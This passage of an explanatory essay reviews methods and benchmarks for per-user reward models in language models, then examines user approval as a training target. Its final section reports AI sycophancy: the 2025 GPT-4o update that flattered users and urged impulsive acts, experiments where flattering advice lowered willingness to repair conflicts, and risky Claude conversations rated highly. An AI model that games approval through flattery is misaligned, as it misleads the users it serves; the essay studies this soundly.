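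Because LoRe's weights can't be negative, Ben's dislike of formality requires a separate basic reward. One basic reward could be 2 × formality and another −2 × formality. Ana then has weights of 1 and 0, and Ben has 0 and 1. Dev, who mildly prefers formal replies (a formality weight of 0.5), would have weights of 0.625 and 0.375. These two rewards couldn't represent someone with a formality weight of 3, because a weighted average can't be more extreme than the rewards it averages.

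Park and colleagues propose a more restrictive method, clustering, which sorts people into groups and learns a reward for each group. If the groups in this example were people like Ana and people like Ben, the method would put Dev with Ana and predict that he chooses the formal reply 98.2% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. But it needs only enough comparisons from Dev to identify his group.

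PAL, a method from 2024, assumes that each user has an ideal response and prefers responses closer to it. This suits preferences for a moderate amount of something. If length is the only feature, a weighted sum can express "longer is better" or "shorter is better", but not "about 200 words is best". An ideal-point reward for a user who wants about 200 words could be −(L − 2)², where L is the length in hundreds of words.

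The two designs are more similar than they look. Expanding the square gives 4L − L² − 4, and the constant cancels in any comparison, so a model with features L and L² can represent this user with weights of 4 and −1. Since the network can learn curved features, ideal points mostly restrict how users can differ. Bose and colleagues point out that one version of PAL is a special case of their formula.

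Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning uses an encoder, a network that turns a user's comparisons into a list of numbers called a latent code. The reward model takes both the response and the code as input. This can capture preferences that no weighted sum of a few features would, but the encoder has to learn to interpret a small set of choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the codes can stop carrying useful information when each user supplies little feedback.

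Their own method, variational factorization, combines an encoder with a weighted average of shared rewards. Each comparison gives an estimate of the user's position and a variance for that estimate, and estimates with lower variance count for more. For example, an estimate of 2 with a variance of 1 and an estimate of −1 with a variance of 2 combine into an estimate of 1.0 with a variance of 0.67. Each shared reward also has a position and a variance, and its weight for the user depends on how close it is to the combined estimate.

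The method also makes less confident predictions when a user's weights are spread over rewards that disagree. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.75 on Ana's reward and 0.25 on Ben's. The formal reply's reward minus the casual reply's is 4 for Ana and −4 for Ben, so the difference has a weighted mean of 2 and a variance of 12. An ordinary weighted average predicts that the user chooses the formal reply σ(2) = 88% of the time. Variational factorization first divides the mean by √(1 + π × 12/8) = 2.39, and so predicts 70%. If the weights are the probabilities that the user is like Ana or like Ben, the correct prediction is 74%.

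Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) replaces the list of numbers with text. It trains one language model to summarize a user's past conversations and preferences, and a reward model to score responses given that summary. A summary might be "prefers short answers and already knows the medical terms", which users can read and correct much more easily than a list of 32 numbers. In effect, PLUS describes the situation so that the user doesn't have to, but it also depends on the reward model using that description properly.

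### Adapting without fitting anything

A language model can also predict a user's next choice from their earlier ones without further training. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that choices alone aren't enough for this. They study a simplified model with one layer of linear attention, which averages the user's choices and applies a fixed linear rule to the result.

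Suppose the two responses in each pair differ by 1 in a single feature, and let θ be the user's weight on that feature. If a choice counts as +1 when it favours the response with more of the feature and −1 otherwise, the average choice is tanh(θ/2). This is 0.46 for a user with a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a user with a weight of 4, so the average only about doubles when the weight quadruples. A linear rule that is right about the first user would estimate the second user's weight as 2.1. It would then predict that the second user chooses the response with more of the feature 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. Sun and colleagues prove that such errors can remain even with unlimited examples.

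The paper describes this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but the proof covers only the simplified model. The choices in the example do determine the weight, because inverting tanh recovers it. When there are several known features that vary independently, logistic regression can recover their weights. The error comes from the linear rule, and a larger transformer might learn a better one.

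Sun and colleagues address this problem by recording how long people take to choose. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and the difference in reward is half the average choice divided by the average response time. For the users above, the average times are 0.23 and 0.12 in the model's units, which gives the correct weights of 1 and 4.

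The researchers tested this with GPT-2 on data from an older experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from a new group of participants, including response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. In a simulation, response times also raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for users unlike those in training, but slightly lowered it for familiar kinds of users.

Response times would be harder to interpret when people compare chatbot answers. Someone comparing two long medical answers may spend most of the time reading. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably. Their theory averages times over several people with the same reward, which isn't possible when the aim is to learn about one person.

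### What the developers of these methods report

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users, each of whom either liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as the length of a response or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features from simulated raters' choices. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in the prompt. But few real people have strong opinions about how many adverbs a response contains, so the language models may have had little chance to use what they had learned about people.

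The per-user reward model also helped select better responses. For each prompt, two language models wrote 40 responses in total, and Barreto and colleagues compared the response their model picked for a user with the one the pooled model picked. The simulated users preferred the per-user model's choice more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

To get closer to real preferences, they then used existing reward models in place of human users, since each model reflects the average judgement of some group of people. They left out examples on which these models mostly agreed. The per-user model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. In another comparison, on familiar users rather than new ones, it scored 61.61%, close to the 61.49% that Poddar and colleagues reported for variational preference learning.

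Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted preferences more accurately than earlier methods on several datasets, including for users who weren't in the training data. Lee and colleagues report the following accuracy on new users:

| Data | Pooled reward | Variational factorization |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse preferences | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR, people's choices between summaries | 60.4% | 62.4% |
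| PRISM, people's ratings of chatbots | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The gain is 4.6 points for simulated users but only 2.0 and 1.4 points for real people. Simulated users follow a fixed formula, while real people are inconsistent and may differ in ways that these models don't represent. In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues reran four earlier per-user methods, and all four did worse than the pooled reward on new PersonalLLM users. The results therefore depend heavily on who runs the comparison and how.

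Better estimates of uncertainty may be a more useful result. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. A chatbot that can detect when its guess about a user is unreliable could give an answer that suits most people or ask the user what they prefer.

### Inferring the income group

A reward model could learn to distinguish the two groups of students in the college-aid example without data on their incomes. Suppose the company's training data includes comparisons between an answer about application fee waivers and one about writing a good essay, and students who choose the waiver answer also tend to choose the grant information. Joint training could then produce a feature that measures how much an answer helps with costs, and a new student's choices about fee waivers would show how much weight they give that feature.

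Suppose low-income students choose the waiver answer 90% of the time and high-income students choose it 30% of the time. A new student has a 20% chance of being low-income, so the odds are 0.25. Choosing the waiver answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the probability to 43%. Choosing the essay answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, which lowers the probability to 3.4%.

With the utilities used so far, the chatbot should mention the grant whenever this probability is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Assuming that a student's choices are independent once we know the income group, this gives:

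| Earlier comparisons | Low-income students who get grant information | High-income students who get other content | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 2.36 |
| 3 | 97% | 78% | 2.57 |
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 2.65 |
| Income group known | 100% | 100% | 2.80 |

One comparison recovers almost half of the loss from a shared answer. But one in ten low-income students then doesn't hear about the grant, whereas all of them would if the chatbot gave everyone the grant information. A low-income student might choose the essay answer because they already knew about waivers.

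These results also depend on the threshold of 1/11. If both groups' preferences were equally strong, the threshold would be 1/2, and a student who had chosen the waiver answer once would still not hear about the grant.

### Who has to be in the training data

If the company had collected comparisons only from high-income students, the model might never have learned a feature for help with costs. A low-income student could then answer any number of questions without getting a suitable reward function, because fitting the weights can't add a missing feature.

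Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's training loss can be from its average loss over the whole population. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the main part of this limit is proportional to

√((W/n + B)/m)

where W is how much the loss varies within one person's comparisons, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the effect of W, so with a fixed number of raters some error remains however many comparisons each of them makes. Suppose W and B are equal and the company can afford 1,000 comparisons. Collecting one from each of 1,000 people would make this term about seven times smaller than collecting 100 from each of 10 people.

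Under the formula, one comparison per person is best, but that would defeat the purpose of joint training, because almost any set of features can explain a single choice if the rater's weights can take any values. A company would need several comparisons from each of many people. Barreto and colleagues also show that if everyone has the same preferences, a per-user model has no advantage over a pooled one and may need more data.

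In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) argues that for learning to be efficient, users must vary enough that their weights span the reward directions that can change the best response. Suppose the features are formality and length, and three users have weights of (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (1, 0). None of them cares about length, so the model could compute the length feature completely wrongly without mispredicting any of their choices. A fourth user with weights of (0, 1) would expose the error.

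A simple check is to multiply each user's list of weights by its transpose, forming the matrix λλᵀ, and average these matrices over users. For the first three users, the average has a 3 in the position for formality and zeros everywhere else. With the fourth user included, both diagonal entries are positive and the matrix has full rank, so an error in any direction changes the reward for at least one user. Full rank is sufficient for Kang's condition but not necessary, because an error that never changes anyone's best response does no harm.

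Kang measures performance by regret, the reward that users lose when the model's top-ranked response isn't their best one. The learner repeatedly fits the features and weights to all the choices so far and samples responses from the resulting policy. If the condition holds, the learner's total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang also proves that, with a fixed dataset of comparisons between the reference model's responses, the data needed to bring regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε).

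These theorems assume a fixed, finite set of users whose true rewards have the shared-feature form. The possible rewards must also form a closed and bounded set and vary continuously. The most demanding assumption is that, for almost every prompt, each user has one best response that beats every other available response by at least a fixed margin. This is at best a simplification, because a language model can usually reword the best response in a way the user would hardly notice. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that comparisons between nearly equal responses are often unreliable.

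The regularity and margin assumptions may also make the diversity condition redundant. If two reward functions are almost identical for every user, the margin ensures that they have the same best responses, so an error that users' choices can't reveal can't change anyone's best response. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets relies on these two assumptions and doesn't mention diversity. If they do imply the diversity condition, the negative result applies to no cases, and the condition would matter only in settings that the theorems don't cover.

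The experiments don't settle this, because they are simulations in which Kang reports that the condition holds. The main one used ten users and ten features, with one run at each of three settings on the same artificial problem. Regret almost stopped growing early on, as the theorem predicts, but Kang did not compare this with a population that lacked diversity. Kang's numerical check on diversity adds up variation across directions, so it could give a high value even if there were no variation in one of them.

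In practice, if a chatbot gains new users every day, the people who supply its training comparisons need to vary in every way that matters to its current and future users.

### Rewarding a chatbot for learning about the user

A chatbot can also learn about a user by asking questions during the conversation. Ordinary RLHF does little to encourage this if the reward model scores each reply separately, because a question scores lower than a helpful answer. Scoring the whole conversation helps, since a good question can then raise the score by improving later answers.

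Developers can also give the chatbot a curiosity reward for becoming more certain about who the user is. In a simple version, the reward for each turn is the increase in the probability that the system assigns to the correct description of the user. These increases add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the chatbot can't raise its total reward by asking the same question repeatedly. Calculating the reward requires the correct description, which is easy to get for simulated users but much harder for real ones.

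In the college-aid example, a truthful answer to a question about family income would raise the probability of the correct group from 0.2 to 1 for a low-income student and from 0.8 to 1 for a high-income student. The average curiosity reward is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the user model also tracks which of two equally popular sports teams each student supports, asking about that would raise the probability of the correct team from 0.5 to 1 and earn 0.5, although the answer wouldn't change any advice about college.

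A better measure is how much the information improves the chatbot's answers. Knowing the income group raises the average utility from 2.0 to 2.8, so the question about income is worth up to 0.8, while the one about sports is worth nothing. The developer would also have to weigh this gain against the drawbacks of asking. A student may find a question about income intrusive, refuse to answer it, or not know the answer. The same information could also help a chatbot flatter or manipulate someone.

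### Signals that mean different things from different people

Most users never compare two answers side by side. They send a follow-up question, rewrite their prompt, copy some text or leave. A user may leave because the answer was complete or because it was useless, so a developer who assigned these signals fixed values, such as +1 for leaving without another question, would reward some useless answers.

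Interaction-grounded learning tries to learn what users' signals mean while learning which responses are good. The system receives the prompt, its own response and the user's signal, but never the reward. In the personalized form, the meaning of a signal can differ between users. The method needs an assumption that links signals to rewards, commonly that a given user's signal depends on the response only through how satisfied the user is. This assumption allows the method to separate signals into groups, but identifying which group means satisfaction requires more information, such as the information that a randomly chosen response is usually bad.

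Suppose 10% of random responses satisfy a user. Eva leaves after 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, and otherwise asks a follow-up question. Farid does the opposite, because good responses interest him. He asks a follow-up question after 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, and otherwise leaves.

| | Leaves | Asks a follow-up question | Signal that means satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
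| Eva | 27% | 73% | Leaving |
| Farid | 73% | 27% | Asking |

Good responses are rare, so the system can treat each user's rarer signal as the sign of satisfaction, and it interprets both users correctly. If leaving had the same fixed value for every user, the chatbot would learn to give Farid answers that he abandons.

The same rule fails for a chatbot that is already good. If 80% of its responses satisfy Eva, she leaves 76% of the time, and the system would treat her follow-up questions as the sign of satisfaction and learn to give her worse answers. A developer could avoid this by occasionally asking users whether an answer helped, which would require far fewer judgements than learning their preferences from comparisons alone.

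## How much per-user rewards have helped in tests

A test of per-user rewards can measure how well a method predicts a user's choices, whether it leads to responses the user prefers, or whether it leaves the user better off. Prediction is the easiest to test because it requires only a record of past choices. But a method can predict choices accurately without leading to good responses, and users don't always benefit from the responses they prefer.

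Suppose the college chatbot has six possible answers for a low-income student: the grant information, the other content and four poor answers. A reward model that wrongly ranks the other content above the grant information, but ranks every other pair correctly, predicts 14 of the 15 choices (93%), yet the chatbot would give the student the wrong answer. The chatbot would give the right answer with a reward model that ranks the grant information first but misorders three of the six pairs of poor answers, even though that model predicts only 80% of the choices.

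The student's own choice can also be a poor guide. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might prefer an answer about essay writing. A reward model could predict that preference and a chatbot could satisfy it, but the student would still miss out on the grant.

### Simulated users made from reward models

Few datasets contain enough comparisons from each person to test these methods, so researchers often simulate the users. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. Ten existing reward models scored every response. Each simulated user is a list of ten randomly drawn weights, and that user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores. One setting controls whether a typical user resembles a single reward model or an even blend of all ten.

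A common alternative to PersonalLLM's simulated users is to tell a model to judge as a person of a certain age or profession would, but users simulated this way mostly agree with each other. In simulated populations of 1,000, a majority of these users preferred the same response on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for PersonalLLM's users.

Zollo and colleagues offer the benchmark as a challenging environment for developing methods, and they don't claim that its simulated users behave like people. Some of its simplifications make the task easier than it would be with real users. A simulated user never contradicts an earlier choice, and its weights stay the same whatever the prompt is about. A real nurse might want a short answer about potassium but a long one about a mortgage.

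A weighted sum also can't favour a response that all ten reward models rank lower. If all ten ranked the grant information below the other content, no simulated student would want to hear about the grant. The test may therefore leave out the people whom a pooled reward serves worst.

PersonalLLM particularly suits methods that treat each user's reward as a weighted combination of shared rewards, because it simulates users the same way. This may be one reason variational factorization gained more on PersonalLLM than with real people.

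In some tests, such as those in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026), one language model, such as Kimi-K2.6, simulates the user who gives feedback during training and then also judges how often the trained model wins. A high win rate shows that the method can adapt to a particular judge, but people may be harder to adapt to.

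### Eight methods on the same data

The methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own data. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on the same three datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and measured how accurately each method predicted users' choices. The datasets differ greatly in how much users disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often the majority's choice matches a given user's |
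|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 81–87% |

The last column shows how well a pooled reward could do if it learned the majority's choices perfectly. For the five people who compared summaries in TL;DR, a per-user method could improve on that by at most 13 to 19 percentage points. People's inconsistency reduces the possible gain further. If someone picks their favourite 80% of the time, even a perfect model of them would be right only 80% of the time. If a pooled reward already predicted 75% of their choices, learning about the individual could add at most 5 points.

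Dong and colleagues call this gap the room for personalization, and the gains were mostly larger where the gap was larger. The methods' results differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, the pooled reward and all but one of the other methods did about equally well.

The exception was a method that showed a language model three of the user's past choices and asked it to predict the next one. It did worst on all three datasets and was close to guessing. Dong and colleagues blame the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model, so a current model might do much better.

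The best method learned a code for each user together with a shared reward model. It outperformed the second-best method, training a separate reward model for each user, by up to 6%. Separate models did so well partly because each user in these datasets supplied thousands of comparisons. But in a test on new simulated users, a method trained to learn from small samples needed only 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to the accuracy of separate models. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was hardly better than using the pooled reward.

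A high average accuracy across users can hide a failure for one of them. One of eight users from PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. If a pooled reward predicted 85% of the other seven users' choices and 33% of this user's, its average accuracy would still be 78.5%. Dong and colleagues found that the pooled reward failed this user, while a separate reward model captured the user's preferences well and the method with the best average captured them only partially.

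### Lower scores on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks a good response above a bad one. For the simulated users, safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, while predictions of the users' choices improved. For the TL;DR annotators, neither the scores nor the predictions changed much.

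This result concerns only the reward models, since Dong and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on them. A chatbot's behaviour would also depend on the KL penalty and the training prompts. Still, a reward model that often ranks a harmful response above a safe one is a bad basis for training, even if it accurately predicts one user's taste in tone and length.

We can't tell how much of the decline comes from personalization itself. Fine-tuning on data with few examples about safety could make a reward model forget what it had learned, whoever supplied the data. The stable TL;DR results show that this doesn't always happen, but those annotators' choices were closer to what an ordinary reward model would predict. Fitting a few user weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed might cause a smaller decline.

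Safety can also change without any new training. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that adapting a language model to a user's identity affected both how safely it responded and how well it did on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

### Why the results conflict

The papers that introduced shared-feature methods reported that these methods made better predictions than a pooled reward. Kang contrasts these results with a 2025 study by Rezk and others, who found that non-personalized baselines often matched or beat personalized methods, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the responses after training.

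Kang suggests that learning may be inefficient when the training users don't vary in the right ways. That is possible, but one simpler explanation is that when people mostly agree, the error from estimating extra numbers for each person can outweigh the small gain from knowing each person's preferences.

Lee and colleagues' reruns of earlier per-user methods suggest that the choice of baseline also matters. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, which would make new methods look better in the papers that introduce them than in later comparisons.

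Better predictions may also leave the responses unchanged, as in the example with six answers. A per-user reward can become more accurate at comparing poor answers that the chatbot would never give.

These explanations can all be true at once. The lack of room for improvement seems to matter most in data from real people, because the gains were small even in papers that favoured per-user methods. A more informative test would use only cases where people disagree. *TasteRoute* (2026) describes such a test for video generation, using pairs of videos where two annotators had opposite preferences. A model that ignores who is choosing must be right for one annotator and wrong for the other, so it scores exactly 50%. The personalized model scored 55.2%.

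A test in the same work measured how often a system picked the video generator that did best for an annotator. Personalization raised this rate from 36.7% to 50.1% in groups of annotators who shared a favourite generator. In the other groups it rose only from 25.9% to 28.7%, which could be due to chance. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from learning what a group has in common.

### Choosing among finished responses

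Developers can also use a person's preferences without training a new policy. Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied routers, programs that choose which of several language models' responses to show. The baseline always used the model with the highest average utility. A router given only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline, and one also given the user's preferences had a predicted win rate of 65%. Since 50% would mean no gain, 11 of the 15 percentage points gained came from adding the user's preferences.

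The personalized router achieved this while choosing models with lower average benchmark scores. A model that is second best for most people can be the best for others, and a ranking by average score doesn't show this.

The routers chose among responses that had already been generated. Choosing a model before it had generated a response worked less well, because the router had to predict what each model would write. To get the full gain, a company would have to generate several responses to every prompt and discard all but one.

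Zervas predicted these win rates from estimates of users' preferences, rather than showing people both responses and counting their votes. Errors in the estimates can inflate the result. Suppose a user has no preference between two responses, but the estimated score for one is 1 point higher. A router that relies on this estimate picks that response, and the win rate predicted from the same estimate is σ(1) = 73%, when the true rate is 50%. Using separate data for choosing and for scoring would reduce this problem.

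Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as personalized routing, and doing both worked better. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes far fewer resources than using several models or training a policy on per-user rewards. But someone still has to find out what the user prefers, and a per-user reward model could help with that even if nobody trains a policy on it.

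The prompt should probably include only the user's values that are relevant to the question. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a test with 152 value profiles from a nationally representative survey and 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. Selecting the values relevant to each question worked better than putting the whole profile in the prompt. Combining this selection with further training, or with direct changes to the model's internal activity, gave the strongest personalization.

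Prompting has less support when people judge the responses themselves. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Hannah Rose Kirk and others in which users preferred responses from models fine-tuned on user preference data over both non-personalized responses and responses from models that had information about the user in the prompt. This is stronger evidence about what people like than a predicted win rate. The two results may be compatible, because information about a person differs from a statement of which responses that person prefers.

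### Text and clicks as evidence of preferences

What people write may be a better source for a statement of their preferences than what they click. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six datasets of purchases and books from Amazon and Goodreads. For clicks, the researchers used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar records. For writing, they gave GPT-5 a user's past reviews and descriptions of the items, without training it on the task. Both methods had to rank the items the user chose near the top.

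Collaborative filtering needed about a million recorded interactions to match GPT-5. It needed 0.8 million to 10 million on the Amazon datasets and 0.3 million to 1 million on the Goodreads datasets. These are totals over all users, so the result doesn't mean that one review is as informative as a million clicks by the same person.

Cruz and colleagues suggest that a review describes characteristics that many items share, while a click records a single choice. To examine this, they used language models to extract thousands of characteristics from review text, along with each user's stated preferences about them. This extracted information predicted choices as well as the original text did. Combining text with interaction data worked better than using either alone, so clicks contain information that people don't write down.

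Chatbot users write all the time, and their messages can reveal their preferences. Someone who replies "shorter, please, and skip the definitions" has stated preferences about both length and expertise, whereas a choice between two replies might not show which preference mattered. The study doesn't show how well learning from such messages would work, because reviews of books and products differ from conversation. GPT-5's training data may also have included many of these books, or even the reviews.

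People's stated preferences are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But on average, only 23% of the categories in either a reader's stated interests or their most-clicked categories were in both. PRISM's participants wrote short descriptions of an ideal AI, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats as "top of mind" preferences rather than considered ones.

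When users' stated interests don't match their clicks, we can't tell from the mismatch alone which to trust. A reader who asks for science news but clicks on celebrity gossip may have described their interests badly, or may regret the clicks.

### AI judges of personalization

AI judges make large tests affordable, but they may overrate personalization. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used 550 conversations between 50 real users and a chatbot. Hired annotators judged three steps of personalization: extracting facts about the user, deciding which ones matter for a new prompt, and writing a response that uses them.

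The models struggled with the first step because real conversations are messy. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the extracted facts compared with those from synthetic conversations. When annotators were uncertain about a fact, it was most often because a model had overgeneralized, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In other cases a model had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user, such as treating the experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own. In a trial with 250 facts, checking them with a small classifier and revising the doubtful ones raised the annotators' acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

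The models then selected too many of these facts as relevant, 20% to 40% more than people did. Their selections were similar, so comparing several models wouldn't have revealed the error.

In the last step, annotators judged the personalized responses better than generic ones in 45.4% of cases, and tied or worse in the other 54.6%. They could still have preferred the personalized responses more often than the generic ones, since the number of ties isn't separated out. AI judges widely rated the personalized responses better, so a test that relied on them would have given a much more favourable picture. The reward models that Zhang, Liu and August trained for this step correlated only modestly with people's ratings.

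*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports a much better result for an AI judge, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of 419 comparisons. The annotators, nine computer science graduate students, picked the response that was "more personalized and useful" for a given profile. An AI judge may be good at recognizing which response fits a profile but bad at deciding whether fitting the profile improves the response. Using the majority's choice also removes some of the disagreement that a judge would otherwise have to predict. In both studies the human raters were judging for someone else, which is a particular weakness when the aim is to learn what one person wants.

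Unnecessary personalization is easy to produce. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked what the time value of money is. The model defined it correctly but also brought up the user's age and tight budget as an intern. In the paper's tests of 13 models, adding user profiles and memories lowered scores for avoiding irrelevant personalization by an average of 45.9% and scores for avoiding preference narrowing by 41.7%.

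For ordinary conversation, the tests support using a person's preferences when they are clear and relevant to the question, but give much less support to training a separate reward for every user. With real people, per-user rewards have typically improved predictions by a point or two, and stating preferences clearly in the prompt may provide much of the benefit these rewards could add. The case for per-user rewards is stronger for users whose preferences differ sharply from the majority's, but the best evidence for that comes from simulations.

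### Whether users end up better off

Tests of long-term benefit have to follow people over time. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 participants to one of three chatbots and had them discuss relationship problems with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One chatbot kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

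Repeated use affected how competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalization did. Without a non-personalized group for comparison, these changes might have looked like effects of personalization. Personalization did affect how people shared information and approached advice, and the effects differed between the two personalized chatbots.

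Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and others in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on participants' social and emotional health. The access didn't make the chatbot more appealing either, but it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend.

Neither trial tested per-user rewards, since the chatbots received personal information as text. Five days is also too short to find out whether advice improved anyone's relationships. The trials are still a useful model for a test of per-user rewards, which would need to randomly assign people to a chatbot trained on either a per-user reward or a pooled one, and later measure something other than their approval.

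For the college chatbot, that could be whether students apply for grants they are entitled to. Suppose each version serves 1,000 students, 200 of them with low incomes, and the per-user reward raises the share of low-income students who apply from 50% to 60%. That is 20 more applications, but the share of all students who apply rises only from 10% to 12%. The average satisfaction rating might hardly move. To see the benefit clearly, the company would have to know which students have low incomes and report their results separately.

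## When a user's approval is the wrong target

A perfect per-user reward would predict exactly which answers each student approves of. It would be the right reward for training the college chatbot if students approved of what is good for them, nobody else had a stake in the answers, and the chatbot didn't change what students approve of.

The argument for relying on users' approval starts from a weakness of ordinary RLHF. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so their judgements may not reflect what everyday users want. A nurse who asks about a potassium test knows better than a paid annotator whether a two-line answer was useful. Per-user rewards also prevent other users from outvoting the nurse.

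### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

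OpenAI also relied too heavily on approval when it decided to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures approval is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way.

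OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The reward was also shared by all users, so the episode is evidence against trusting approval whether or not a company personalizes its rewards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

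### Liking advice and benefiting from it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic advice affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which other people had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either sided with the narrator or didn't. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

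| Difference made by sycophancy, on a seven-point scale | Written conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, and they were more willing to use that chatbot again. A reward fitted to their ratings would therefore favour the advice that made them less willing to apologize.

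The experiments measured intentions, so we don't know how many participants later apologized. Nobody independently judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel reassured. The experiment with written conflicts is stronger on this point, though its participants had nothing at stake.

Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.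 Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Most of these conversations show only a potential for harm, and people who rate responses may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer to someone else's judgement.

People's preference for agreeable responses varies across datasets, so it would be wrong to conclude that they generally reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used an AI model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community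 Alignment.

Much of this preference for agreeable responses was reasonable, because users often made valid claims. When users made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, people in Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Whether approval rewards flattery therefore seems to depend on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

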